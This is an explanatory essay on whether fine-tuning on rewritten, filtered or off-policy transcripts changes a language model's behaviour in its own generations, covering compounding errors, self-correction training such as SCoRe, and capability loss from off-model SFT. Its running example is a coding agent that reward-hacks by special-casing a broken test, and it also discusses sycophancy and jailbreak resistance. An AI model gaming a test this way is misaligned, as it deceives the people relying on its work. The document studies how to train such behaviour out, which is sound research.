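# Whether behaviour learned from rewritten text transfers to a model's own generations

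## What rewriting training text does, and why a model's own outputs can differ

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Its developers then train it on a much smaller set of examples that show how they want it to behave. Many of these examples begin as the model's own transcripts, such as conversations, coding sessions and worked answers. Where a transcript contains a false claim, a bad step or a harmful reply, a person or another model corrects it, and the developers train on the corrected version. They hope that a model that has learned to predict good text will also behave well when it writes its own.

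Corrected text usually also carries the corrector's vocabulary, layout and habits of reasoning, and a model trained on it may learn these but little of the correction itself. Below, the *student* is the model being trained, and the *rewriter* is the person or model that edits or replaces text before the student trains on it.

### How a model writes, and what fine-tuning scores

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one, and the program adds that token to the context before the model runs again. The *state* is everything in the context when a token is drawn: the prompt, any tool results, and whatever the model has already written. If a model writes in its fourth line that a file doesn't exist, that claim is part of the state for the fifth line, whether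 or not it is true. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of the model's outputs in a task, with any user messages and tool results in between.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the tokens in supplied example responses. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y_1 to y_T, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | s_t), where s_t = (x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

and θ stands for the student's weights. Training adjusts θ to make this sum small. In a task with tools, the tool results and user messages belong to the states, but developers normally leave their tokens out of the sum.

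Every state s_t in the formula comes from the training text. If the student would have put a wrong token at position 12, the loss penalises it there, but the student still predicts position 13 from the correct text. In use, it predicts position 13 from text that includes its error. So SFT directly shapes the student's behaviour in states that the training text contains, while its behaviour in states it reaches by its own writing depends on generalisation.

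### Four ways to rewrite a transcript

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a model that runs commands and edits files, to make a failing test pass, but the test itself is wrong. At step 31 of 50, the agent adds a line that recognises the test's input and returns the expected value. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task's measure in a way its designers did not intend. The developers would rather the agent reported the broken test.

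The developers could run the task many times and keep only the runs in which the student reported honestly. Filtering leaves every token as the student wrote it. If the developers kept all the samples, the average gradient at the start of training would be zero, since the average of ∇log p(y) over the student's own samples is Σ p(y)·∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0. Once they discard some runs, training moves the student toward whatever the remaining runs share and the discarded ones lack. That will include the honest report, but it may also include other features, such as brevity if honest runs tend to be short. Filtering can't supply a behaviour that the student never samples, and it discards the runs that went wrong, which contain the states where the student needed help.

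Editing part of the trajectory keeps those states. The rewriter leaves steps 1 to 30 alone and replaces step 31 with a message about the broken test. *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (Kirkby and O'Neill, 2026) describes a similar method, in which a grader and a refiner repair the model's generations, and places it closer to the student's current behaviour than ordinary SFT. Steps 32 to 50 followed from the deleted step, so somebody has to cut or rewrite them. If the developers include the first 30 steps in the loss, they also train the student to repeat whatever led it to the bad decision.

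Replacing the whole response is simpler. A stronger model or a human expert does the task from the beginning, and the student trains on all 50 steps. After the prompt, the transcript may not contain any states like those the student would reach.

The remaining option, *context distillation*, is to move a response to a new prompt. The developers add an instruction such as "if a test is wrong, report it", sample from the student, and then train it on the result with the instruction removed. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) traces the idea to Askell and colleagues, who in 2021 trained the effect of a prompt containing fourteen example conversations into a model's weights. Snell, Klein and Zhong generalised it in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). They put a task input in a detailed "teacher" prompt, sample a completion, keep the part they want (the final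 answer without the working, for instance), and train the same model to produce that part from a bare "student" prompt. Teacher and student start with identical weights, unlike in ordinary distillation, so the training signal comes only from the difference in prompts and from how much of the output the developers keep. On ten language tasks, this training raised the student's score without instructions from 9.0 to 34.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The teacher, which saw the instructions, scored 43.4.

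*Recontextualization* covers a wider set of cases, in which developers sample responses under one prompt and train on them as if they had answered a different one. The second prompt may even invite bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) count bias-augmented consistency training, a method they adopted from Chua and colleagues, as an example of recontextualization. They asked a model a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the user's message also contained a hint toward a wrong answer or a trick to get around the model's refusals.

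### Who wrote the text, and in what context

*On-policy* text is sampled from the student in the same context in which it trains. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state.) *Off-policy* text is text that the student would be unlikely to produce in that context, whoever wrote it. *Off-model* text, which a different model wrote, is one kind of off-policy text.

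Text can be off-policy without being off-model, as the moved responses show. The student generated them, but it would rarely have done so without the extra instruction. The more the instruction changed the student's output, the more off-policy the responses are. Even filtered samples in a fixed dataset drift off-policy during training, because the student's weights change with every step.

There is some evidence that a text's authorship matters separately from its probability under the model. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, the researchers had models answer questions under a system prompt telling them to talk like a pirate, then trained each model on its own pirate answers under a normal system prompt. The pirate answers are off-policy under the normal prompt, but training on them did little or no damage to the models' abilities, except on an instruction-following test that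 penalises the pirate style. Training on another model's ordinary chat answers often did much more harm to mathematical reasoning.

Irpan and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. To reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, they trained models on either fresh answers from the student or stored answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model. The stored answers gave worse results for every model they trained, apart from a tie on sycophancy for the smallest. But the stored answers came from a different model, were lower in quality and followed outdated guidelines, so the comparison can't show which of these differences caused the worse results.

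### Compounding errors

Well before language models were useful, robotics researchers found that a model's own actions can lead it into situations missing from its training data. In *imitation learning*, a model learns from examples to predict an expert's action in each situation. If a car learns to steer this way, its training data covers only the middle of the road, because the expert never leaves it. Once a small error takes the car toward the verge, it is in a situation the data doesn't cover.

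Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the learner's average chance of error per step, measured in states that the expert visits, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the learner's expected total cost and J(π*) for the expert's. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The bound contains T² because the learner has T chances to make its first error, and that error can spoil up to T later steps. The bound is tight, since in some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of the length.

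Suppose a task has 50 steps and the chance of error is 1% per step. If the learner never recovers from its first error, step t goes wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^t, and the expected number of wrong steps is about 10.9. If it recovers immediately from every error, the expected number is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which is less than a twentieth as many at the same per-step error rate. With 100 steps, the expected number is about 37 without recovery and 1 with it.

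Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the standard remedy, which they presented at a conference in 2011 under the name DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". The procedure runs in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's trajectories.
2. The learner performs the task itself and so visits its own states, errors included.
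3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The developers add the new pairs of state and action to all the earlier ones, train the next learner on the whole set, and return to step 2.

In early rounds the expert may also take control some of the time, because a poor learner reaches states that a better one never will. At the end they keep the learner that does best on validation data.

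The gain also depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's errors. Ross and colleagues proved that if ε is the learner's error rate in its *own* states, and one wrong action followed by expert play adds at most u to the total cost, then the extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly in T. If even the expert couldn't repair the error, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

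In the coding example, a trajectory written entirely by a stronger model may contain no errors, and therefore no example of noticing one. An edited trajectory does contain such an example, at a state the student reached. But an earlier version of the student reached that state, and DAgger repeats its rounds because the states shift after each round of training, so the rewriter has to keep working on fresh transcripts.

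### When the log loss avoids the quadratic growth

For some years the square in Ross and Bagnell's bound looked like a basic defect of learning from demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra replied in 2024 that it need not be, provided that the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss in SFT. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for language models. Let n be the number of training trajectories and Π the set of policies that the student could represent. With probability at least 1 − δ,

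D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here between the student's complete trajectories and the expert's. The length T doesn't appear. If some measure scores whole trajectories from 0 to 1, the student's average falls short of the expert's by at most D.

This is compatible with the 10.9 wrong steps because Ross and Bagnell took the error rate ε as given and asked what could follow from it. In the example, a 1% error rate per step gives a 39.5% chance of at least one error in 50 steps. The log loss is summed over the whole trajectory, so training with enough data lowers that total, and longer trajectories end up with a smaller error per step. If the score counts wrong steps, and so can reach T, a factor of T returns, but not T².

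The conditions matter a good deal for rewritten text. The expert's policy must lie in Π, so that the student could in principle reproduce it exactly. The size of Π must not grow with the length of the trajectory. Sharing the same weights across all positions helps to ensure this. The training data must be complete trajectories, drawn independently from the expert's policy.

Rohatgi and colleagues showed that when the student cannot represent the expert, the error of next-token training can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, even though a good model exists within Π. No training objective built as a sum of per-token losses avoids this, including those used in interactive methods like DAgger. Two common causes they mention are a weak student imitating a strong teacher and an expert acting on information the learner doesn't have. Rewriting easily produces the second. A rewriter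 who has read the whole transcript, or has the answer key, can insert a correct suspicion at step 5 that nothing in the state at that point supports. Training on such text can teach the student to write confident suspicions without giving it the information behind them.

Spliced transcripts can also violate the last condition. If the developers score only the corrected step and leave the 30 steps before it out of the loss, training doesn't teach the model to handle those 30 steps as the rewriter would, and the guarantee about complete trajectories doesn't apply. For a network with billions of weights, log |Π| is also enormous, while a fine-tuning set may hold only a few thousand examples, so the bound is probably too loose to guarantee anything about a particular run. The 2024 result shows that quadratic growth is not inevitable, but whether a given student avoids it has to be measured.

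### How wording can dominate the loss

Compounding errors explain how a student model could learn the right behaviour on the training text but lose it when generating its own. The student might also learn little of the behaviour in the first place, because most of the training loss comes from other aspects of the text.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a rewriter's response has 200 style tokens, which determine its phrasing, headings and order of checks, and one decision token, which commits the response to reporting the broken test. A token to which the student gives probability p has a loss of −ln p nats. Suppose the loss is 1.5 nats on each style token (a probability of about 22%) and 3 nats on the decision token (about 5%).

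| Part of the response | Tokens | Nats per token | Total nats | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 200 | 1.5 | 300 | 99% |
| Decision | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1% |

The student could reduce its total loss by 3 nats by making the decision certain, or by 20 nats by lowering its average loss per style token from 1.5 nats to 1.4. nrehiew's *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* describes the same effect as pressure from SFT on the student's whole output distribution, including syntax and reasoning, and not only on the part that the new task needs.

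Some of the 300 nats would be there even if the student had written the text itself, since sampling is random and even a model's own tokens have probabilities below 1. As the calculation for filtering showed, that part of the loss doesn't push the student in any direction on average when the text is on-policy, so only the excess matters. The student can also learn the decision despite a large loss on style. If a thousand examples all report the broken test, one token in each may be enough. The size of the loss is also a poor guide to the harm that training does. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, the improbability of the training text under the student correlated only weakly with the loss of ability, and lists of three-digit numbers did less harm than chat answers although the numbers were harder for the student to predict.

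### Telling the two outcomes apart

After training on the corrected transcripts, the coding agent may have learned to report a broken test when it encounters one in its own work. Or it may have learned to write like the rewriter, with a tidy plan and a sentence about checking assumptions, and still add the special case at step 31. In either case, its training loss can fall and its transcripts might look better on a quick reading.

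A *supplied-state test* gives the model the earlier part of a trajectory and scores only the continuation. For example, the developers could paste in 30 steps from an old transcript and see what the agent does at step 31. The test takes little compute, every run reaches the decision of interest, and different models face exactly the same state. But the model being tested didn't generate those 30 steps. If they resemble the training text, the test measures the student in the states where SFT shaped it most directly, so a good score doesn't rule out any of the compounding described above.

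In an *own-generation test*, the trained model produces the whole trajectory. This is much closer to how people will use the agent, but it needs more runs because many never reach the decision being studied. If one run in ten meets the broken test, 200 runs yield only about 20 relevant decisions. The overall rate of cheating can also fall for an unrelated reason, such as the agent giving up early more often, so it helps to record how often the agent reached the decision as well as what it did there. A student that does well from supplied states and badly from states it reaches itself has learned something about the behaviour but can't apply it in its own runs.

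Neither test rules out style as the cause of an improvement. To check for that, the developers can use a control matched for style: they have the same rewriter rephrase the transcripts without correcting the behaviour, train a second student on those, and compare the two students. If both improve equally, the corrections contributed nothing measurable. The developers can also have the student paraphrase the corrected transcripts in its own style, which keeps the decision but removes most of the rewriter's wording. If the improvement remains, it did not depend on the rewriter's style.

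An experiment by Snell and colleagues illustrates how much a missing control can hide. They used context distillation to teach a student that each of four index numbers stood for a different task, after an earlier round had taught it a different assignment. In one version of the training data, each number appeared only with its own task's kind of input. The student reached 68% accuracy with the right number, which would look like success on its own. But it still did the task that matched the input 61% of the time when given the wrong number, so it was mostly going by the input and ignoring the number. When they mixed the inputs across all the numbers, that rate fell to 16%, while accuracy with the right number was similar to before, at 70%.

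## Self-correction training that works on supplied mistakes and fails on the model's own

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, ran both a supplied-state test and an own-generation test on the same student. They studied *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model answers a problem, reads an instruction to look for a mistake, and answers again without being told whether its first answer was wrong. The instruction begins "There might be an error in the solution above" and appears whether the first answer was right or wrong.

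The main model they trained was Gemini 1.5 Flash. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with 500 kept for testing. Before any training, the model got 52.6% of the problems right at the first attempt but only 41.4% when it revised its answers, because it changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### Two ways to build a correction trace

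A correction trace contains a problem, a wrong first attempt, the instruction, and a right second attempt. In one example from the paper, n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder of (n+2)(n+4)(n+6). The first attempt correctly simplifies the product to 192 but gives the remainder as 1. The second reduces each factor before multiplying and gets 3.

Kumar and colleagues sampled many two-attempt runs from the untrained model and made training sets from them in two ways. The first follows STaR, a method by Zelikman and colleagues that trains a model on its own successful outputs. It keeps only the runs in which the model turned a wrong answer into a right one, so each second attempt is a real revision of the first. The other method, *Pair-SFT*, joins a wrong answer and a right answer to the same problem as if the model had corrected itself. It can use any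 problem that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, but the right answer need not address the particular error before it. Kumar and colleagues ran three rounds of the STaR-based method and one round of Pair-SFT.

They also tried adding traces in which both attempts were right, to teach the student to leave correct answers unchanged. The last two columns below are shares of all 500 problems.

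| Training on MATH | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right traces | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right traces | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The untrained model lost 11.2 points of accuracy between attempts, while the model trained with Pair-SFT gained 1.8. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The trained model corrected 27 wrong answers, compared with 23 for the untrained model.

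### The same student on old and new first attempts

To find out why, Kumar and colleagues measured how well the Pair-SFT student corrected two sets of first attempts throughout training. One was a fixed set, sampled from the initial model before training. The student wrote the other set itself, so that set changed as its weights did. The correction rate on the fixed attempts rose during training, for training problems and slightly for held-out ones, but the rate on the student's own attempts fell substantially.

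The rise on training problems could be partly memorisation, since the student had already trained on right answers to them. The held-out problems are the better comparison, and there the improvement on fixed attempts was small. The paper plots this result as curves, which are hard to reconcile with the table. In the table, the finished student repairs slightly more of its own errors than the untrained model did. The rate may have risen early in training and then fallen, but the paper doesn't discuss the difference.

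Their coding experiment shows a similar contrast. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They tested it on supplied mistakes with MBPP-R, in which a model repairs faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. Pair-SFT raised the repair rate from 47.3% to 59.8%. They tested it on its own answers with HumanEval, another set of Python problems. Without Pair-SFT, the model gained 3.0 points between its first and second attempts; with it, the model lost 1.8 points.

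HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that is a net gain of five problems against a net loss of three. The difference is clearer in the repairs alone. The untrained model fixed 13 of its 76 wrong programs (17%), and the student fixed 7 of its 72 (10%). The two tests also use different problems, and the student had trained on problems like those in MBPP-R, a confound that the MATH curves avoid.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the failure to *distribution shift*. The student learned to correct the initial model's mistakes, but training changed which mistakes it made. This resembles the compounding-error problem in imitation learning, but with only two steps. Alternatively, the student may have already stopped making the easy mistakes, leaving only hard ones to correct. That probably explains little of the failure on MATH, because Pair-SFT barely changed first-attempt accuracy there.

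### Collapse into tiny edits

The other diagnosis is *behaviour collapse*, in which the student learns to repeat its first answer with little or no change. Kumar and colleagues measured this with edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, divided by the combined length of the two attempts. A score of zero means a verbatim copy. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, but students trained with STaR or Pair-SFT made much smaller edits and often none. The most extreme case in the table is Pair-SFT with right-to-right traces, which on 500 problems never corrected a wrong answer or changed a right one to a wrong one in its second attempt.

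The log loss probably encourages this. Two solutions to the same problem share much of their setup and notation, so a student can predict most of the second attempt by copying the first. The few tokens that correct the mistake contribute little to the total loss, like the single decision token in the earlier broken-test example.

Training on fresh data doesn't prevent the collapse. Kumar and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the student wrote both attempts and received a reward when the second was right. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the student soon stopped proposing different answers. A student can earn the full reward on the training problems either by learning to repair its mistakes or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. The reward doesn't favour the first strategy, though only that one would help on a new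 problem where the first answer is wrong.

### SCoRe's two stages

Their remedy, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), has two stages:

1. The student writes both attempts and earns a reward for a right second attempt. A strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to the initial model's, so it can't succeed simply by improving those.
2. Both attempts earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The second also earns a bonus of 10 × (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. A repair is therefore worth 11 at the second attempt, a right answer left alone 1, a wrong answer left wrong 0, and a spoiled answer −10.

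The bonus applies only to the second attempt's tokens, so it doesn't reward the student for writing a bad first answer in order to fix it.

SCoRe addresses distribution shift by sampling both attempts from the current student, and addresses collapse with the first-stage penalty and the second-stage bonus. On MATH, it reached 60.0% at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. The gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus. Replacing reinforcement learning in the second stage with STaR also reduced the gain to 2.2, with a second-attempt accuracy of only 58.4%. On 500 problems, each of these reductions in gain amounts to about ten problems.

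The paper's headline result on MATH is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction over the untrained model. Changing fewer right answers to wrong ones accounts for 14.4 of those points, and fixing more wrong answers accounts for 1.2. In coding, the student fixed 25 of its 78 wrong HumanEval programs (32%), which is better evidence that it learned to repair mistakes. On PaLM 2's faulty programs, SCoRe scored 60.6% and Pair-SFT 59.8%, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the two students about equally good at correction.

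### Later results with other models

Both Gemini models are long out of date, and SCoRe's gains have not carried over to every setting. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on Korean mathematics, using a standard reinforcement learning method without SCoRe's two stages. They then gave each model wrong solutions to 100 problems it had originally failed from each of two datasets, and counted visible corrections that led to the right answer. The rate was between 2% and 10% in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and 29% in the other.

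The models were much better at correcting themselves in English than in Korean. With prompting alone, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 68% of a set of student errors in English and 35% in Korean. Kim and colleagues therefore first tuned a small group of neurons involved in processing Korean, using worked corrections written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that moved from English, through a mixture of the two, to Korean. After the same reinforcement learning, the correction rate was between 53% and 71%, except for one model, whose rate rose only from 2% to 4% on the easier dataset.

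So reinforcement learning on a model's own samples did little until supervised training on another model's text had made self-correction available in Korean. Some of the increase may be a change in style, because the count includes only visible corrections and the tuning text was full of phrases like "wait, something doesn't feel right". Overall accuracy rose by 2.7 to 8.7 points with the tuning and by 0.2 to 3.4 without it. Kim and colleagues supplied the wrong solutions, so their test can't show whether the models would catch new mistakes of their own.

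In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) reimplemented SCoRe on two open models and tested a related skill, keeping a right answer when someone argues against it. Average first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. But when a challenger argued for a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B kept its right one 49.6% of the time, down from 53.4% before training. Gemma-2 9B improved from 24.8% to 31.9%. SCoRe's training includes no counter-arguments, and these runs lasted 250 and 100 steps, compared with 3,000 for the original on MATH. The result is evidence against broad transfer, but weaker evidence about whether SCoRe works on its own task.

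Supervised training on corrections did no better in Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), *First Try Matters*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B, varying the share of traces in which a wrong answer was corrected from none to all. The remaining traces came from the same model, covered the same problems and also included rechecking, but of answers that were already right. This is close to the style-matched control described earlier. All the training sets raised accuracy by similar amounts. For Llama, it rose from 7.9% to about 26%. In the trained models' own reasoning, the chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, with no upward trend as the share of corrections increased.

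Self-correction can help on some tasks even without training. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that prompting alone gave consistent gains when the model had something definite to check on a second look, such as whether its answer met explicit constraints.

### Stale mistakes or corrections that can't transfer

In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote both halves of every MATH trace. Because no outside rewriter took part, the result can't show that rewritten corrections fail to transfer to a model's own outputs. The pairs were still off-policy, since the model would rarely have followed a given wrong answer with the right one it was paired with. The comparison of first attempts supports the claim that a fixed set of mistakes becomes less representative of the student's mistakes as training goes on.

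*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried something close to supervised training on fresh mistakes, which should fix the problem if staleness is the only cause. The student attempted a problem, a stronger model wrote a better answer, and the researchers trained the student to produce that answer after its own attempt. They then repeated the process with new attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama 2 7B scored 37.3% on its first answer after two rounds and 55.0% on a majority vote over five successive answers. A vote over five independent first answers scored 51.0%, so voting accounts for much of the gain, and the remaining four points are the better estimate of what revision added. Training on the same stronger-model answers without the student's attempts before them reached only 31% to 34% over five turns.

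Using the stronger model to write the corrections also seems to have helped. With Mistral 7B as the student, one round of training on the stronger model's corrections gave 59.2% over five turns. One round on the best of 16 samples from the student itself gave 39.5%, below the 44.4% from voting over independent answers. Corrections in another model's words can therefore transfer, at least in school mathematics, when they respond to the student's recent mistakes.

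Training on fresh mistakes wasn't sufficient in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. STaR had three rounds of it, and even its better version gained only 0.4 points between attempts. The researchers also sometimes added first attempts from the initial model to SCoRe's training, which could help substantially when data was limited. The student still wrote a new correction to each of these old attempts and received a reward for it.

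None of these experiments separately varies the age of the mistakes and who wrote the corrections. A direct test would train four students with the same supervised method, using either fixed or refreshed first attempts and corrections from either the student or an outside rewriter. It would then score each student on mistakes that student had just made. If refreshing the attempts closed the gap regardless of who wrote the corrections, the main cause would be outdated mistakes. If students trained on refreshed attempts with outside corrections still failed, the cause would be the outside rewriting.

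## Fine-tuning on another model's answers and the reasoning style it imposes

In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, and the models soon picked up its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained model and 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the trained models' answers as at least equal to ChatGPT's.

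The students didn't gain ChatGPT's knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the larger LLaMA model scored 20% before training and 15% after, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a chattier style may explain part of the fall. When the researchers instead trained the same model on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble the test, it scored 27%. The model could therefore learn a narrow skill by imitation, but it learned mostly style from broad chat data. The students also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution, and Gudibande and colleagues found that they wrote less toxic text as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did.

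### Ordinary chat answers and the loss of mathematics

LLaMA had little mathematical reasoning ability to lose, but recent models have a lot, and training them on another model's chat answers can remove much of it. Prasanna, Xu and colleagues showed this in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026.

The student models included three Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each teacher answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests. The researchers trained each student on the answers with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then gave the student 200 problems from each of four tests. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, MMLU has multiple-choice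 questions on many subjects, and MATH-500 and a set of Olympiad problems require extended mathematical working.

Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly did not drop. On MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems, some students did much worse. The loss varied widely between pairs, and within MATH-500 it was larger on the harder problems. With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so small differences between pairs mean little. Alpaca contains a few simple maths problems, which might have taught the students bad habits directly, but removing them made no difference.

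On MMLU the student writes a single token, so it never has to build on its own reasoning. A solution to an Olympiad problem can take hundreds of tokens, so the pattern fits the compounding errors described earlier. Compounding errors don't explain why chat answers would make the student a worse reasoner in the first place. Prasanna and colleagues considered four explanations.

### Weak teachers, surprising text and noisy weights

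The simplest explanation for the loss is that the student imitates a teacher less able than itself, which may contribute but can't be the main cause. Chat answers carry some evidence of their writer's ability, and a student could fit them better by matching that level everywhere. But Qwen models also lost ability when they trained on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are. Across all the pairs, weaker teachers tended to do more damage. The two Llama models produce most of that trend, because they are poor at mathematics and their answers tend to harm other students, and without them the correlation drops to 0.389. The line fitted to all the pairs also predicts a substantial loss when teacher and student are equally good.

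Another possible cause is how surprising the text is to the student. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is high when the student would be unlikely to write the text itself, and training on such text might change the weights erratically. Prasanna and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the main cause, given the weak correlation and the milder effect of three-digit number lists mentioned earlier.

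Later results add evidence that fine-tuning does more damage when the training text is improbable under the student. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, compared versions of the same responses rewritten by different models, and the damage to a small Qwen student increased with how improbable each version was under that student. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B as the student, they excluded from the loss the 5% of the teacher's tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability. The student scored about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, before training, 48.0% after training on every token, and 63.3% after training with those tokens excluded.

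Average perplexity may be the wrong thing to measure. When a student predicts an arbitrary three-digit number, it spreads its probability over many digits, so training on one of them doesn't override a strong preference. In a chat answer, the student may be almost certain of the next word while the training text has a different one. Both cases produce a high loss, but only the second trains the student away from how it normally writes. If that is right, loss measured only on tokens where the student was confident should predict the damage better than perplexity does.

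The third explanation is that training on another model's text adds something like random noise to the weights, which should hurt the student in every context. To test this, the researchers trained the student on an even mixture of answers in its own style, tagged mode A in the prompt, and answers in the teacher's style, tagged mode B. On the mathematics tests, the student kept its ability when the system prompt named mode A and lost it when the prompt named mode B.

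This rules out damage that applies in every context. It is slightly weaker evidence about ordinary off-model training, because half of the mixture trained the student to keep answering as it always had, and that half could have repaired noise as it arose. However, the repair would have had to spread from chat answers to Olympiad problems without also spreading to cases where the tag was present.

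### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

Prasanna and colleagues favour the explanation that the student takes on a reasoning style it isn't good at using. They use "reasoning style" to mean a model's habits when it works on a problem: its usual phrases, the order of its steps, how it breaks the problem up, what it checks and what notation it uses. Qwen models, for example, tend to lay out mathematics in LaTeX and markdown, and often use them even in casual chat. Llama 3.1 8B rarely uses them in its chat answers, and Qwen models trained on those answers stopped using them for mathematics too. Developers train a model to reason through reinforcement learning on its own outputs, so it has practised only its own style.

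The researchers offer five pieces of evidence and describe each as weak alone. The strongest, in their view, is that a little training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of its mathematical performance. Those answers were unrelated to the tests, so they could hardly have retaught the mathematics from scratch.

In the second experiment, which changed no weights, a damaged Qwen model continued solutions that the undamaged Qwen had started. Its performance improved quickly as the openings got longer. Because the openings also give away part of the solution, Llama models were given the same ones for comparison, and they improved much more slowly. This makes it less likely that the openings helped only by giving away part of the solution, although a stronger reasoner might also make better use of the same hints.

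The third piece of evidence is the number lists, which contain no reasoning and so shouldn't change how a student reasons. The fourth comes from Qwen3 models that can answer either directly or after reasoning privately. The researchers trained these models on the teacher's answers with the reasoning switched off, then tested them with it switched on. The damage was smaller, as the style account predicts, because the models did their mathematics in the private reasoning, which the training hadn't included. A developer who wants to change what a reasoning model tells users could therefore try training it with the reasoning switched off, at least when the behaviour doesn't depend on the reasoning.

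In *inoculation prompting*, developers ask for an unwanted feature during training so that the student learns less of it by default. Including ten examples of Llama's answers in the training prompt sometimes reduced the damage, mainly for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek. Including ten examples of Qwen's answers never reduced it.

#### What has to count as style

The earlier pirate experiment, in which models kept their mathematical ability after training on their own pirate answers, supports this account but also complicates it. The study's first author, who posts as SebastianP, later cited the result when another researcher suggested that on-policy text might be special. In his view, text that the student model wrote under a different prompt had worked about as well.

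But pirate talk is also an unfamiliar style. If it does no harm, "style" in this theory must mean something closer to working method, such as which step comes next and when the model stops to check, rather than vocabulary or tone. A student talking like a pirate may still factor the same polynomial in the same order. This is plausible, but the evidence that the teacher's text changes working method, and that this change causes the loss, is mostly indirect. The visible example, LaTeX and markdown, is about layout. A direct test would have the student keep the teacher's layout but use its own order of steps, and then do the reverse.

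The same damage has another possible explanation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's output distribution on the new task, measured by KL divergence from the original model. Training on a few of the student's own answers would shrink that distance, so the recovery result fits their account and the style account equally well. The pirate models fit their account less well, since they lost little even though they had presumably moved a long way from normal speech.

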